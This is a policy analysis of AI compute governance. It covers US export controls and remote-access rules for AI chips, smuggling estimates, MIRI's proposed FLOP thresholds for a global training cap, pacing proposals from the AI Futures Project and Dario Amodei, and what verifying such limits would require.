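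The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it wider authority. It now says that a 2023 rule already covered some of these services, an interpretation that data centres may contest. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years.

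### Sales to China in late 2026

The Trump administration relaxed the controls on direct sales before it tightened those on rentals. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese buyers. The conditions included outside review, a limit tied to sales to US customers and a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

Chip approvals can overstate a country's computing capacity, because approved chips may not have been shipped. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. If Tencent's were all H200s, they could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But none of the 880,000 had been shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted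 H200 shipments to China.

Congress may make the restrictions harder to reverse. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported. The defence bill had not yet passed. Each of the three bills acts on a different part of the supply:

| Bill | What it would restrict | Main provision |
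|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Finished chips and remote access | Blocks sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation |
| Match Act | Chipmaking machines | US officials negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign suppliers |
| Chip Security Act | Diversion after sale | Exported chips need location tracking or inventory monitoring |

Eastland describes the Overwatch ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the updated version permanent. That difference matters more to a forecast of Chinese training runs than most errors in the chip data. An 18-month ban delays purchases, but a permanent one leaves China dependent on its own chips, rented capacity and smuggling. The Match Act would slow the growth of China's chip production.

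### Smuggling and chip location

Public estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At H100 speeds, 10,000 chips could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 140,000 could perform 3.8 × 10^26. This range is therefore too wide to show whether smuggled chips alone would support a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

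If the charges are true, criminal cases give a minimum for how many chips are smuggled. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, each billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, nearly enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Prosecutors find only some shipments, so cases can't show the total or whether smuggling is growing.

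Location tracking is meant to show when a chip leaves the country of its declared buyer. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that the technology was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign customers, "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The announcement weakens the group's objection, but Nvidia has not yet shown how well the system works against a customer trying to deceive it.

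If the Chip Security Act's tracking works, the government could replace a patchy estimate of exported hardware with a nearly complete register of new sales. The register would still omit chips sold before the duty began. The Act applies to chips sent abroad, but about three-quarters of known AI computing power is in the United States. A regulator would need separate reporting from American data centres to cover the sites where the largest runs are most likely.

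### A global cap on training

The most detailed published design for a ban on large training runs comes from MIRI, whose technical governance team has drafted an example of an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers:

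| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Declared and approved in advance; inspectors can monitor or pause it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Use of models that existed before the agreement | Allowed |

The agreement allows for changes to the thresholds and for exemptions, such as for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The ban on new training would still be severe. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the permitted compute. The limit on post-training would also have blocked DeepSeek-R1, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to turn V3 into a reasoning model.

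Like Heim and Koessler, MIRI uses compute as its measure because a limit on it can apply before training starts. Nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, and MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

The low limit also accounts for improvements in training methods while governments negotiate. MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one or two years after the proposal. Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for that score falls threefold a year, it will reach the permitted 10^24 FLOP in about 19 months, or in about a year if it falls sixfold a year. The limit might therefore allow new models as capable as the leading ones of 2025, unless the agreement took effect first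 and halted progress in methods.

MIRI's proposed agreement would try to halt algorithmic progress by restricting research on better algorithms. Inspectors would probably allow monitored training runs to use only methods that predate the agreement. A chip count would give them the register of chips they need, but they would also need records of every run above 10^22 FLOP and enough access to recognise a forbidden method.

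The register would include clusters as small as 16 H100s, which MIRI concedes are probably too small to monitor reliably. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed throughout would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation they would need nearly six years, which makes a hidden run large enough to be banned less plausible. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is much easier to evade, because the same chips would pass it in three weeks at that utilisation.

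Extra inference on existing models would also still be possible. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines what that means for MIRI's three thresholds.

### Slowing development without a FLOP limit

Other proposals aim to slow the leading companies without setting a limit on the size of a training run. "Pacing" means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe four ways for the US government to do this. They call their proposals tentative.

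The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. The group regards this as a stopgap. A more lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5% to limit the harm from any mistake in the design.

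A percentage limit still leaves a large company with a lot of compute. If a developer had the equivalent of a million H100s, a 5% limit on research would leave it 50,000 chips, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If it had previously used half its chips for research, the limit would cut its research compute by nine-tenths. But if its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in about two and a half years. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares based on the measured ability of models, ideally using private tests that companies can't prepare for.

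As an alternative to the shares, they propose that companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule targets the feedback in which each model helps build a better successor, so it would slow progress most if that feedback were strong. Auditors would have to know when training ended and recognise when someone was using a model for AI research, but they would not need to know its training compute.

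Dario Amodei's proposal, published on 30 November 2026, includes a similar delay. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try 14 days. Epoch's capability index has recently risen by about 16 points a year. At that pace, it rises 12 points in nine months, about three or four in 60 to 90 days, and less than one in 14 days. Epoch's scores are uncertain by several points, so no one could use them to verify the effect of the 14-day wait.

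Amodei would also let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes a related proposal to move resources from risky automated research to uses such as inference and new applications once a threshold is crossed.

The AI Futures group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk itself. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, such as 1% a month. This would reward companies for choosing slower but safer methods. It would also depend heavily on estimates that nobody can check against experience. At 1% a month each, three companies would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. The group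 gives these figures only as an example. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company.

These proposals need different evidence, and a chip count contributes less as the rule gets closer to the danger:

| Limit | Data an inspector needs | What hardware data contribute |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's FLOP tiers | A register of chips, logs of runs, and the methods used | A ceiling on each site's total |
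| Minimum shares for inference and safety | What each chip is working on | The total that the shares refer to |
| Delay before a model assists research | Completion dates and records of the model's use | Very little |
| Maximum risk | Employee-level access and expert judgement | Background for the estimate |

Hardware data may not reveal a slowdown in training. Infocom reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next advanced model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic used its chips for other work in the meantime, an outside observer counting them would have seen no change.

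### Would a cap slow research on better methods?

A limit on training compute might fail if developers could keep finding ways to train with less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this using 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments had taken and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would still have been possible under caps of different sizes.

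A cap alone would have stopped only about half the innovations, whether it limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer ran on a single machine with eight older chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 250 times less than the level at which MIRI's monitoring would start.

Caps on operations and caps on hardware stop different work. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. But some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a cluster, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. MIRI's register would include a cluster of that size, even though the experiments would not count as a large run.

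Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware to run the necessary experiments. Controls may still limit how large a model companies in those states can train and how many users they can serve. The data therefore give more support to using export controls to limit the size of training runs than to using them to stop a rival from inventing new methods.

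His estimates have errors in both directions. Published papers omit failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds in larger models, so the true research effort was greater. But researchers also used more compute than they strictly needed, and would have economised under a cap. The sample leaves out post-training and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. The finding that half the innovations survive a tight cap does not show whether they were the more valuable half.

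Caps might also have more effect in future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median requirement will reach 10^24 operations in 2028, which is the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Hardware needs are also growing, towards about 1,000 H100s.

### The reply from supporters of limits

Barnett, who works at MIRI, does not see his result as a case against limits. He argues that a cap has to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research, which is why MIRI's agreement includes research controls. He also thinks safer development is probably worth some loss of speed. His argument is coherent, but it shifts the hardest part of enforcement from counting chips to restricting ideas that a few people can develop on a small machine.

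Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. This gives supporters of a cap a stronger argument, because a cap would limit the benefit of those methods even after they were discovered. The finding doesn't show how long that effect would last.

Sam McCandlish objects that pacing has to follow what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Going by his disclosure about Claude, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would have changed little at Anthropic in 2026. The AI Futures proposals largely meet his objection, because they measure ability directly and restrict the use of new models in research. MIRI's lower cap would have stopped far more training than one at 10^26, but it would still need lowering as methods improved.

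The usual objection to any limit that the United States adopts alone is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American models lead by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. China's progress relies partly on distilling American models and copying American methods, so slower American progress would slow China too. They suggest using the year to improve security and seek an agreement, and speeding up again if China were about to take the lead. This plan works only if the US government can tell how close China is. The evidence is mainly test scores and uncertain estimates of Chinese hardware, and a four-month error would equal a third of the available time.

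### What verification would have to cover

Lifland and colleagues think auditors working inside the companies would probably be enough for a domestic rule. The auditors could compare each company's chip inventory with records of how it used the chips, and the government could punish false statements. Software that produces tamper-resistant records could add assurance without exposing a company's code or its users' conversations.

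Countries that distrust each other would need stronger evidence, because a state can control the building, the staff and the suppliers. An agreement would have to combine sales records and inspections with equipment that limits or reports what a cluster does. Lifland and colleagues think this equipment still needs rapid development. Without it, countries might have to shut down most of their chips to convince each other that training had stopped.

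The other requirement is to account for nearly every chip. If inspectors missed 1% of a world stock of 15 million H100 equivalents and one owner held all the missing chips, that owner could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is 400 times MIRI's limit. Public datasets of clusters currently omit most of the world's capacity. Governments that want the option of a cap later would therefore have to start recording chips at the point of sale before they agree on its level.
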